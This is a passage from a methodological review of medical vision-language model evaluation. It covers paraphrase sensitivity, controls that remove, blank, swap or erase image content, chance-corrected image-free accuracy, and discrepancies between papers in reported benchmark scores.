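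These rates count a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, so they rise with the number of paraphrases. For MedGemma 4B on MIMIC-CXR, the rate is 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five. Counting each question-paraphrase pair separately gives only 4.8%. A reader could easily mistake 15.6% and 4.8% for the results of two different models. The 4.8% is also hard to reconcile with this model's rates for each type of paraphrase, the lowest of which is 7.2%.

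Replacing a term with a synonym caused few answer flips, 6% to 8% across the models. Rearranging the sentence caused 10% to 15%. Changing the wording about presence, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", caused 25% to 35%. An evaluation that only swaps synonyms would therefore overstate the models' stability.

### Stable models that make little use of the image

A model that ignored the X-ray and always answered "no" would have a flip rate of 0%. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore repeated 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, once with a blank image and once with a different patient's X-ray.

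| Model | Flip rate with the real image (%) | Same answer with a blank image (%) | Different answer with another patient's image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

MedGemma 27B has the lowest flip rate, but it also changes its answer least often when the image is removed, so some of its stability probably comes from answering from the question alone. The researchers describe a trade-off between stable answers and use of the image, but three models are too few to establish one. CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern, because it is less stable than MedGemma 4B and also depends less on the image.

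A model can be right to give the same answer after the X-ray is replaced. If most patients don't have the finding in question, "no" will usually be correct for both images. MedGemma 27B was also the most accurate of the three models on questions with verified answers, at 74.8%.

Wording seems to affect MedGemma 4B's answers less when the model is given the real image. On questions about whether a finding is present, paraphrases changed its answer 44.3% of the time with a blank image, far more often than with the real one. In a sample of 200 PadChest X-rays, the area of the finding received 8.4% of the model's attention in cases where the answer flipped, compared with 14.2% where it didn't. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this difference also suggests that flips are more common when the model makes poor use of the image.

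### An internal feature that responds to formal wording

Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked inside MedGemma 4B for a cause of these flips, in which rewording a question changes the model's answer. They examined 158 clear flips with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and weak for casual ones such as "Can you see X?" The model tended to answer more cautiously when this feature was active.

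Removing the change in this feature between a question and its paraphrase undid an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference between "yes" and "no", and fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips. Setting the feature to zero for every question cut the flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. The feature is therefore one cause of flips in this model, but most flips remain without it.

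The researchers also used a program to rewrite each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", but this cut the flip rate only to 12.4%. With greedy decoding, there would have been no flips if the program had always given a question and its paraphrases the same wording. It probably often failed to do so because it recognised only 14 findings and their common synonyms.

### Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning

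When a model's answer flips between two questions, the flip is a fault only if both questions have the same correct answer. "Is this image abnormal?" is a broader question than "Does this image contain pneumonia?", because an X-ray with an enlarged heart is abnormal without showing pneumonia. McLaughlin and colleagues treat the two questions as equivalent and instruct GPT-5.1 to count "abnormal" as a diagnosis of pneumonia.

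The chest X-rays without pneumonia were all labelled "No Finding", so asking whether an image is abnormal or whether it shows pneumonia should give the same 50 positive cases. But a model that noticed only an enlarged heart in a patient with pneumonia would get credit for calling the image abnormal. With a more realistic mix of patients, the two questions would often have different correct answers.

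The problem is more serious with the skin images, because those without melanoma show harmless moles. A model could reasonably call a mole abnormal, but the scoring marks this as wrong. With the one-word instruction, MedGemma called all or nearly all of the skin images abnormal. Its accuracy was about 50%, compared with 63% when it was asked directly about malignant skin cancer. Some of that gap probably arises because the two prompts ask different questions.

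Some paraphrases in *PSF-Med* may also change the meaning of the question. One replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Pneumothorax is air around the lung, while atelectasis is a loss of air inside it, so nearly the same phrase stands for two different conditions. Other paraphrases add words such as "any" or "significant". If there is a small amount of fluid around the lung, the right answer may be "yes" to a question about "any" fluid but "no" to one about "significant" fluid.

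The automatic filter is unlikely to catch paraphrases that change the correct answer, because average similarity was nearly the same for pairs that flipped (0.966) and pairs that did not (0.969). The researchers chose the threshold of 0.90 after two people checked 100 pairs, and they acknowledge that a formal human review would strengthen the test. If 5% of the paraphrases changed the correct answer, they could account for much of a flip rate of 4.8% per paraphrase.

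However, altered meaning is probably not the main cause of the flips. If it were, good models would tend to flip on the same questions, but the average correlation between models' flips was only 0.07. Altered meaning also can't explain why LLaVA-Med's answers changed for every X-ray when McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the options with a direct question about the same disease.

A smaller set of hand-checked paraphrases avoids much of this doubt. *When to Trust the Answer* (2025), a study of questions about surgical images, reworded 35 question templates and checked that each kept its clinical intent, its answer type and the object it referred to. The images and correct answers stayed the same, so any change in the score comes from the wording.

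Larger sets of reworded questions often change more than the wording. In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built RoMed, a set of 144,000 reworded questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. They tested versions of LLaVA-Med that they had trained on those datasets. On VQA-RAD, one version's recall on open-ended questions fell from 51.6 with the original questions to 26.5 on RoMed, and its accuracy on closed-ended questions fell from 75.4% to 61.9%.

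These drops are much larger than any in the pathology study, where accuracy did not measurably change. One likely reason is that LLaVA-Med had trained on the original style of question. Another is that GPT-4o wrote new answers along with the new questions, so recall may have fallen partly because the reference words changed. GPT-4o also checked its own questions to confirm that they needed no extra medical knowledge. The result suggests that models trained on a benchmark's usual phrasing may do worse when that phrasing changes, but it does not isolate zero-shot prompt sensitivity.

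### Prompts and unusual anatomy

Since wording can change so many answers, a better prompt might correct a known weakness. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, using images of rare anatomy such as a hand with six fingers or two kidneys fused into one. Their benchmark has 100 of these images and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, with simple questions about counts, sides and sizes. Average accuracy across 25 models was 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones, compared with 91% and 83% for three medical students.

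The researchers tried nine other prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three only rephrased the request in a polite, direct or terse style. Three changed the structure of the reply by asking the model to reason step by step, answer first or reconsider its answer. The other three told the model to use only what was visible, describe the image first or reason in German.

None of the nine closed the accuracy gap between typical and atypical images, which was 36 points for GPT-5, 41 for Gemini and 26 for Llama with the original prompt. Small gains are still possible, because a prompt that helped by 3 or 4 points would be hard to detect with only 100 atypical images. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy on these images runs from 38% to 50%. Individual answers may also have changed more than the averages did.

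Many answers changed when the models had to give them in a different form. For counting questions, the researchers asked two models to draw a box around each structure and then counted the boxes. The count matched the model's original answer in 62.0% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.3% for Qwen3-VL 235B. The gap between typical and atypical images remained for both models.

Telling the model that the image might show rare anatomy helped more than rephrasing. It raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points for seven of the eight models tested, but lowered it by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. Asking the model to act as a medical expert and ignore population biases did not help. In Zhang and colleagues' pathology study, however, adding one line that assigned a persona significantly changed Qwen3-VL's accuracy. Evaluators who add such a line for only some models, as the MedGemma team did on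 VQA-RAD, can't assume that it has no effect.

The strongest effect came from a prompt that supplied an answer. It told the model that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave the matching answer, and asked for a different one only if there was direct visual evidence. The suggested answer was correct for atypical images and wrong for typical ones.

| Model | Atypical images, original prompt → suggested answer (%) | Typical images, original prompt → suggested answer (%) |
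|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 → 95 | 80 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 → 82 | 81 → 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 → 50 | 67 → 57 |

With the new prompt, accuracy on all 200 images rose by only about 6 points for GPT-5 and 2 for Gemini, and hardly changed for Llama, but GPT-5's and Gemini's errors moved from one half of the test to the other. This suggests that a mistaken note on a referral could mislead these models even when the image clearly contradicts it. The effect is not strictly prompt sensitivity, because the new prompt contains new information.

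Mayer and colleagues produced a similar reversal by asking for a clinical decision instead of an observation. For example, the model had to decide whether one neonatal team was enough for a delivery, rather than count the foetuses on the ultrasound scan. On 70 such questions, GPT-5 was right in 88.6% of atypical cases and 22.9% of typical ones. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. GPT-5 scored about 56% overall, while always choosing the cautious option would score 50% without using the image.

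## Accuracy that does not come from the image

No-image accuracy is a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions when the evaluator withholds or blanks the image. It is rarely zero. Random guessing on yes/no questions is right half the time, and a question about a long-term smoker who coughs up blood suggests lung cancer even without the X-ray. The question and its answer may also have been in the pretraining data. Accuracy with the image includes correct answers from all these sources, so it can't show on its own how much the model got from the image.

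### Controls that remove or change the image

Evaluators use several controls, and each measures something different.

| Control | What the evaluator does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | Leaves out the image and keeps the prompt unchanged | How often the model is right from the text alone | Some models refuse to answer, which lowers the score |
| Announced omission | Tells the model that the image is missing and asks for a guess | How well the model guesses on purpose | The extra instruction changes the prompt |
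| Blank image | Sends a plain grey or black picture | Whether the answer needs any image content | The model may refuse, or take the empty picture as a sign that nothing is wrong |
| Swapped image | Sends another patient's image, with the same or the opposite label | Whether the answer follows the label of the image | Everything else in the image changes too |
| Erased lesion | Fills in the lesion and leaves the rest of the image alone | Whether the answer depends on the lesion itself | The edit may leave traces of itself or of the lesion |

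The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version fine-tuned on PMC-VQA questions, using 100 questions from each of four datasets.

| Model | Real image (%) | Blank image (%) | No image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| After further training on PMC-VQA | 58.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 |

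The original model's accuracy is 22 points higher with the real image than with no image, while the trained model's is only 4 points higher. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the trained model doesn't rely on images. But both models score about 13 points higher with the real image than with a blank one. The two comparisons may differ because the original model often fails to choose an answer when it receives no image, while the trained model has learned to choose one regardless. With 400 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, too small to explain the 20-point difference between the models when neither receives an image.

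When images are silently omitted, models often answer as if they had seen them, so an evaluation program that loses its images through a bug can still produce a believable accuracy. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. GPT-5, asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, wrote a normal report with findings and an impression.

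### The Mirage ratio and chance correction

Asadi and colleagues then measured how much accuracy models keep when images are silently omitted. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three were medical: MedXpertQA-MM, MicroVQA (1,042 questions about microscope images) and the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

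The ratio of accuracy without the image to accuracy with it counts lucky guesses as accuracy that the model kept. Suppose a model scores 80% on yes/no questions with the image and 60% without it. The ratio is 75%, but random guessing would score 50%. The model's score is 30 points above chance with the image and 10 points above chance without it, so only a third of its above-chance accuracy is image-free.

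In general, let a be the accuracy with the image, b the accuracy without it and c the chance level. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the k without the image by the k with it gives:

image-free share = (b − c) / (a − c)

Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the image was higher than the gain from adding it. On yes/no questions this is almost guaranteed, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and the image can add at most 50 points.

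For two of the medical benchmarks, they give the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images. The table uses these counts to compute both measures, assuming five options per question. The first row comes from *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026), which tested five open-weight general models on GMAI-MMBench, a large multiple-choice benchmark of medical images, with black images in place of the real ones.

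| Benchmark | Model | Without image (%) | With image (%) | Chance (%) | Ratio (%) | Image-free share above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAI-MMBench | Average of five models | 26.0 | 47.2 | 23.8 | 55 | 9 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 20 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 20 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 20 | 49 | 31 |
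| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 20 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 20 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 20 | 47 | 25 |

The correction matters most on GMAI-MMBench, where the models keep more than half of their accuracy without the image, almost all of it by guessing. The models clearly use the image. Across GMAI-MMBench, SLAKE and PathVQA, they got 60.9% of the questions they had answered correctly wrong when the image was replaced with a black one. For open-ended questions, which are hard to guess, the figure was 82.4%.

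The main finding of *Mirage* holds in a weaker form on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA after the correction. Models reach between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy without images, which is still a lot for benchmarks meant to test vision. But the counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict the claim about every model and benchmark. It scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them, and on MicroVQA it scored 32.1% and gained 36.7 points. The claim and the counts may come from different runs.

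The difference between GMAI-MMBench and the other two is partly due to method, since some models may refuse to answer when given a black image. It probably also depends on how much the wording of each question reveals about the answer.

The chance level can be too low a baseline. Always answering B on PMC-VQA scores about 31%, so 31% is a fairer value of c there than 25%. The corrected share becomes unstable when a is close to c, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. A model that scores 27% with the image on four-option questions is barely above chance, so no calculation can show where its accuracy comes from.

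### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and its accuracy was lower on all three than when they left out the image without telling the model. They conclude that the usual check misses many questions that a model can answer from the text. They also suggest that a model works in a different mode when it assumes that an image is present.

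The conclusion about the usual check is reasonable, at least for this model. The idea of two modes is more speculative, because the announcement also included a request for GPT-5.1 to write a reason for its choice, and even smaller changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

The silent prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Pro, the name alone raised no-image accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, perhaps because the model's pretraining data included these datasets. An ordinary prompt without the name would probably give lower no-image accuracy.

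### A filter that removes too much

*Mirage* also proposes cleaning a benchmark by having every model in the comparison answer every question without the image, then deleting each question that at least one model gets right. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this deleted 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, a general exam benchmark.

The filter would delete many of these questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, all three are wrong, and the question is kept, with probability (4/5)³, or 51.2%. The filter would delete about 49% of a benchmark whose text contained no clues, or 87.5% if the questions were yes/no. The share rises with more models, reaching 89% for ten models guessing among five options.

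The observed 74% to 77% is well above 49%, so the models did get some answers from the text, though not necessarily by using the same clues. If the three models' correct answers on MicroVQA were independent, their no-image accuracies would predict a deletion rate of 79%, close to the observed 77%. Clues that all three models could use would make their correct answers overlap and lower the deletion rate. MedXpertQA-MM shows stronger evidence of this overlap, since the same calculation predicts 82% and the filter deleted 74%.

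The filter also deletes questions that need the image. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 questions correctly with the image. The filter kept about 56 of these and deleted about 661, of which Gemini 3 Pro had answered at most 335 correctly without the image. The filter therefore deleted at least 326 questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right only with the image, because another model had got them right without it.

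The remaining questions are unusually hard. Accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5–68.8% to 15.4–23.2%, about what guessing would give. These low scores don't show that the models can't interpret microscope images, because every model answered all the remaining questions wrong when given only the text, and a model that falls back on the text will often score below chance. Some of these questions may also be ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer.

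Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute, but they use them to rank the models. The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on both. The gaps between them were 2.0 points on 514 questions and 1.1 points on 428, which chance could easily produce.

A less strict filter would test a model on each question several times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and delete only the questions that the model gets right much more often than chance. Another remedy is to remove the options, as *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* does. This removes any clues in the wrong options but requires a judge to grade the free-text answers.

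### Beating radiologists without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't accept images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test set, the model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

This shows that ReXVQA's questions and options contain patterns that reveal the answers, but not that zero-shot models use them. Any model trained on ReXVQA's training set could learn these patterns and score highly without using the X-rays. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way, whereas the radiologists had no such practice.

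A model without images can also beat radiologists for the simpler reason that every question in the test set has the same correct answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, the text-only version of MedGemma 27B, received the questions without the X-rays. The table compares its accuracy with that of always answering yes and always answering no. The total also includes 696 questions, not listed separately, about whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray.

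| Questions | Text-only MedGemma 27B (%) | Always "yes" (%) | Always "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,548 | 55.3 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| 452 in which the finding is always present | 91.8 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,400 with the finding present or absent | 46.4 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

The model's tendency to answer "yes" explains the 91.8%, which could be mistaken for expert performance. On the 1,400 mixed questions, the model scores lower than a baseline that always answers "no".

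Across all questions, the text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than two models that received the X-rays, LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%). This score excludes 251 questions that the text-only model declined to answer. Counting them as wrong lowers its accuracy to 49.8%, which is still higher than the other two models' scores but lower than the score from always answering "no".

A claim that a model outperforms radiologists means little unless the test includes enough patients without the disease. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. It therefore scored 100% on 80 X-rays that all had the finding it was asked about, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. The text-only model scored 83.8%. On a balanced set of 200 X-rays, two of the same radiologists scored 82.0% and 86.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

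### Swapping the X-ray

To test whether a model's answers depend on the image, Lotfinia and colleagues took the questions each model had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The new X-ray had the same label for the finding in one test and the opposite label in the other, so the correct answer changed only in the second test. The difference between how often a model changes its answer in the two tests is zero if it always gives the same answer to a question, whatever the mix of "yes" and "no" in the dataset.

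| Model | Answers changed, same label (%) | Answers changed, opposite label (%) | Difference (points) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 61.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

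(Gemma's difference doesn't match the other columns exactly because it covers slightly fewer questions. Balanced accuracy covers the questions whose answer depends on the X-ray.)

When the image changes, Mistral Small 4's answers change about as often if the label stays the same as if it reverses, so they don't follow the finding. The model would still pass a simpler test that only checks whether answers change with the image.

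The four systems at the top of the table keep 40% to 52% of their correct answers when the label reverses. These rates do not establish that the systems answer those questions from the text. The image-only classifier never receives the text of a question and has a separate classifier for each finding, yet it keeps 40.5% of its correct answers because it misreads many of the new X-rays. A model that reads images poorly and one that ignores them can look similar on this measure alone, so the swap test needs both labels.

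The same study shows that testing a model with a blank or irrelevant picture can be misleading. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer that the three image-using VLMs (Gemma 4, MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL) gave to a question about a finding was "no". Their accuracy then equals the share of answered questions whose correct answer is "no". Without the X-rays, they would score 0% on a dataset in which every finding is present, and so seem to depend on the image completely, but 100% on a dataset of healthy patients, and so seem not to need it.

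### Erasing the lesion

Swapping the whole image can't show whether the model used the lesion or something that often accompanies it, such as a chest tube. Lotfinia and colleagues also placed a black rectangle over the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. The three image-using VLMs then changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. These low figures don't necessarily mean the models looked in the wrong place, because the rest of an X-ray often contains useful evidence. The two radiologists who read the same altered images changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers.

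Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used a cleaner edit, in which an image-editing program filled in each lesion to look like the surrounding tissue. As a control, the program made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The main measure is the share of images with the lesion erased on which the model no longer reports the finding, minus the same share for the control images. A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit would score zero on this measure, as would one that always gives the same answer.

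The table shows six of the models, tested on 219 images with a lesion and 288 without.

| Model | Correct when the lesion is present (%) | Finding reported after erasure (%) | Finding reported on images with no lesion (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| Lingshu-7B | 52.7 | 32.0 | 12.5 | 41.6 |
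| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.4 | 54.3 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 49.8 | 30.1 | 22.9 | 26.5 |

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra are about equally good at reporting lesions that are present, so ordinary accuracy would not show the difference between them. Lingshu misses almost half of the lesions but has the second-largest gap of the six models, so its answers depend on the lesion more than its accuracy suggests.

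Testing only with blank images would have missed the problem. When the researchers replaced 183 of the lesion images with plain grey, all nine commercial models they tested asked for a better image, and none reported a lesion. On the same images with the lesion erased, the models reported it 42.1% to 56.8% of the time. The models were using the image, but many of their answers seem to have come from the area around the lesion or from traces of it.

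The erased images may still contain traces of the finding. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist read 36 of them without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 where they did not see it, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The effect therefore doesn't depend on poor editing, though 20 images is a small sample and more radiologists have yet to finish reading. Also, 105 of the 219 questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, so "yes" could be correct if the image showed a second one. On the questions that named the finding, the models still reported it on 37.7% to 53.5% of erased images.

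Results on edited images can also be too favourable. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way, and its gap rose to 75.8 points. They also tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pairing a frame that showed a polyp with one from the same video that did not. On these its gap was 24.3 points, the same as before training, while Gemini 4 Argon's was 46.6. Training had improved MedScope-4B's performance on images with erased lesions but not its ability to distinguish real frames with and without polyps.

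### The same exam questions with and without images

Opposite changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions, once with the images and once without. Each question then falls into one of four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, or wrong both times. The net effect of the image is the share of questions right only with it minus the share right only without it.

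Images changed whether the answer was right on about one question in six for Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The model answered 8.3% of questions correctly only with the image and 8.0% correctly only without it.

Images raised the commercial models' accuracy by 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. Without images, these models averaged about 82% on the physicians' questions but only about 32% on the nurses'. Xun and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of image. Physicians' questions usually describe the patient in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis, which the scan then confirms. Most of the nurses' questions are about a chart or table, and a model can't work out the numbers in it from medical knowledge. The 39.8-point gain is a rough figure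 because the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 36 nurses' questions.

A small image effect on physicians' questions may therefore mean only that the exam seldom requires reading scans, so it doesn't show that a model is bad at reading them.

The eight medical models gained almost nothing from the images, which Xun and colleagues describe as limited use of visual evidence. That is probably true of some of the models, but the Japanese text may also be a cause. On questions without images, Hulu-Med 7B scored 29.7% and MedGemma 4B 34.0%, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5. A model that can't handle a question in Japanese will gain little from the image. Running the same test in English would show how much of the result is due to language.

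### Pairing a true finding with an invented one

The evaluator can also keep the same image and change the question. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProbMed, a dataset built from 6,303 images. It pairs questions about what the image shows with questions about invented findings, positions or organs. A model gets credit only if it answers "yes" to everything real and "no" to everything invented. The models tested are now old, but the method is still useful.

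The researchers first tried the idea on 118 questions from VQA-RAD, adding to each a second question whose correct answer was "no".

| Model | Average accuracy per question (%) | Both questions right (%) | Exactly one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.1 | 30 |
| LLaVA | 62.3 | 25.4 | 74 |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 48.3 | 15.3 | 66 |

The last column is twice the difference between the other two. If a model answers every question "yes" or "no", it gets exactly one of the pair right when it gives the same answer to both. LLaVA did this on about three quarters of the pairs, which accounts for most of its 62.3% accuracy.

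Some of the fall from the first column to the second is expected, because the second requires both answers to be right. A model that answers each question correctly 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get both right 49% of the time. GPT-4o did slightly better than that.

The paper's title also needs to be read carefully. Random guessing gets both questions of a pair right 25% of the time, but a model that always answers "yes" never does. A model that favours one word can therefore score below random guessing even if it gets some information from the image. A correct pair also doesn't prove that the model used the image. The invented findings were chosen at random, so a model might reject some of them because they are rare in that part of the body.

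### Which controls a zero-shot score needs

Every accuracy should be reported alongside the chance level and the accuracy of the best constant answer. Both can be computed from the answer key without running a model. For yes/no questions, balanced accuracy or separate results for "yes" and "no" would have immediately shown that LLaVA-Med's accuracy did not come from the image.

The evaluator should also repeat the whole test with the same prompt but no images, and preferably a third time with blank images. If the results of these two extra runs differ widely, the evaluator should check for refusals first. The number of refusals should be reported because refusals lower accuracy without the image, which can make the model seem to use the image better than it does. The evaluator can then report how many percentage points the image adds to accuracy and what share of the above-chance accuracy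 remains without it.

A claim that a model detects a particular disease needs a further test, in which each image is swapped for others with the same and the opposite label. This requires only the labels that most datasets already have. It also identifies models whose answers are stable because they ignore the image, which the flip rates in *PSF-Med* do not rule out. Lesion erasure is worth the effort when the claim is that the model detects the lesion itself, but it requires a matched control edit, specialists to check the result, and some unedited pairs from the same patients. Training a text-only model on the benchmark's training set is also useful, but it tests the benchmark rather than any zero-shot model.

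Small test sets make all of these comparisons less precise. The 95% margin of error for the gain from the image is 1.96 × √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of questions the model answers correctly under only one condition, g is the gain and n is the number of questions. Hulu-Med 4B's gain of 0.3 points on 2,579 questions has a margin of 1.6 points. If d were the same on a test of 250 questions, the margin would be 5 points, and the test would not reliably detect a gain of 4 points from the images.

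## Why the same model has different scores in different papers

HuatuoGPT-Vision (Chen et al.) and Lingshu (Xu et al.) both report zero-shot results for LLaVA-Med-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B on datasets with the same names. The table shows the published accuracies in percent.

| Model | Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Difference | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | VQA-RAD | 51.4 | 53.7 | +2.3 | Unknown |
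| LLaVA-Med-7B | SLAKE | 48.6 | 48.0 | −0.6 | Different questions, similar score by coincidence |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | PathVQA | 56.8 | 38.8 | −18.0 | Open-ended questions added |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | PMC-VQA | 24.7 | 30.5 | +5.8 | Unknown |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B | VQA-RAD | 68.1 | 61.4 | −6.7 | Possibly open-ended questions added |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B | SLAKE | 76.9 | 69.5 | −7.4 | Open-ended and Chinese questions added |
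| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B | PathVQA | 63.5 | 44.4 | −19.1 | Open-ended questions added |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B | PMC-VQA | 58.2 | 56.6 | −1.6 | Possibly a different version of the test set |

HuatuoGPT-Vision scores higher than LLaVA-Med on all four datasets in both papers, but its average lead is 21.3 points in Chen and colleagues' results and 15.2 in Xu and colleagues'. The largest difference between the two papers' scores for the same model is 19.1 points, about four times the average lead that Xu and colleagues report for Lingshu-7B over the next-best model of similar size.

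### The 18-point gap on PathVQA

Half of the PathVQA questions that Xu and colleagues tested are open-ended. Chen and colleagues don't state which PathVQA questions they used, but they probably used only the closed-ended ones, because the single prompt they report for all benchmarks lists options and requires a letter as the answer. Open-ended questions have no options.

Their scores after further training also suggest that they used closed-ended questions. An 8B model they trained on PathVQA's training split reached 93.0%. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* lists 90.9% as the best earlier accuracy on PathVQA's closed-ended questions, while the best word-overlap score on all questions is only 62.7.

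Including the open-ended questions could explain the whole gap. If LLaVA-Med gets 56.8% of the closed-ended questions right, it needs about 21% on the open-ended ones to reach Xu and colleagues' 38.8% overall. The corresponding figure for HuatuoGPT-Vision is about 25%. Both figures are plausible for questions whose answers are hard to guess.

### The other three datasets

On VQA-RAD, the same calculation gives a believable result only for HuatuoGPT-Vision, which would need 53% on the open-ended questions. LLaVA-Med would need 57%, which is higher than both its own accuracy on closed-ended questions and HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy on open-ended ones. Something else must have raised LLaVA-Med's score, such as a different checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights), a different prompt or a lenient judge. The published details aren't enough to tell which.

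Chen and colleagues state that they used only the closed-ended English questions in SLAKE. Xu and colleagues used all 2,094 test questions, of which 60% are open-ended and about half are in Chinese. LLaVA-Med's scores in the two papers still differ by only 0.6 points, so similar scores are weak evidence that two papers used the same protocol.

For PMC-VQA, both prompts end with "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly", so the wording probably didn't cause the difference in scores. Xu and colleagues used the 33,430 questions of version 2, while Chen and colleagues don't name a version. If Chen and colleagues used the 2,000 hand-checked questions, random error could explain the 1.6-point difference for HuatuoGPT-Vision but not the 5.8-point difference for LLaVA-Med.

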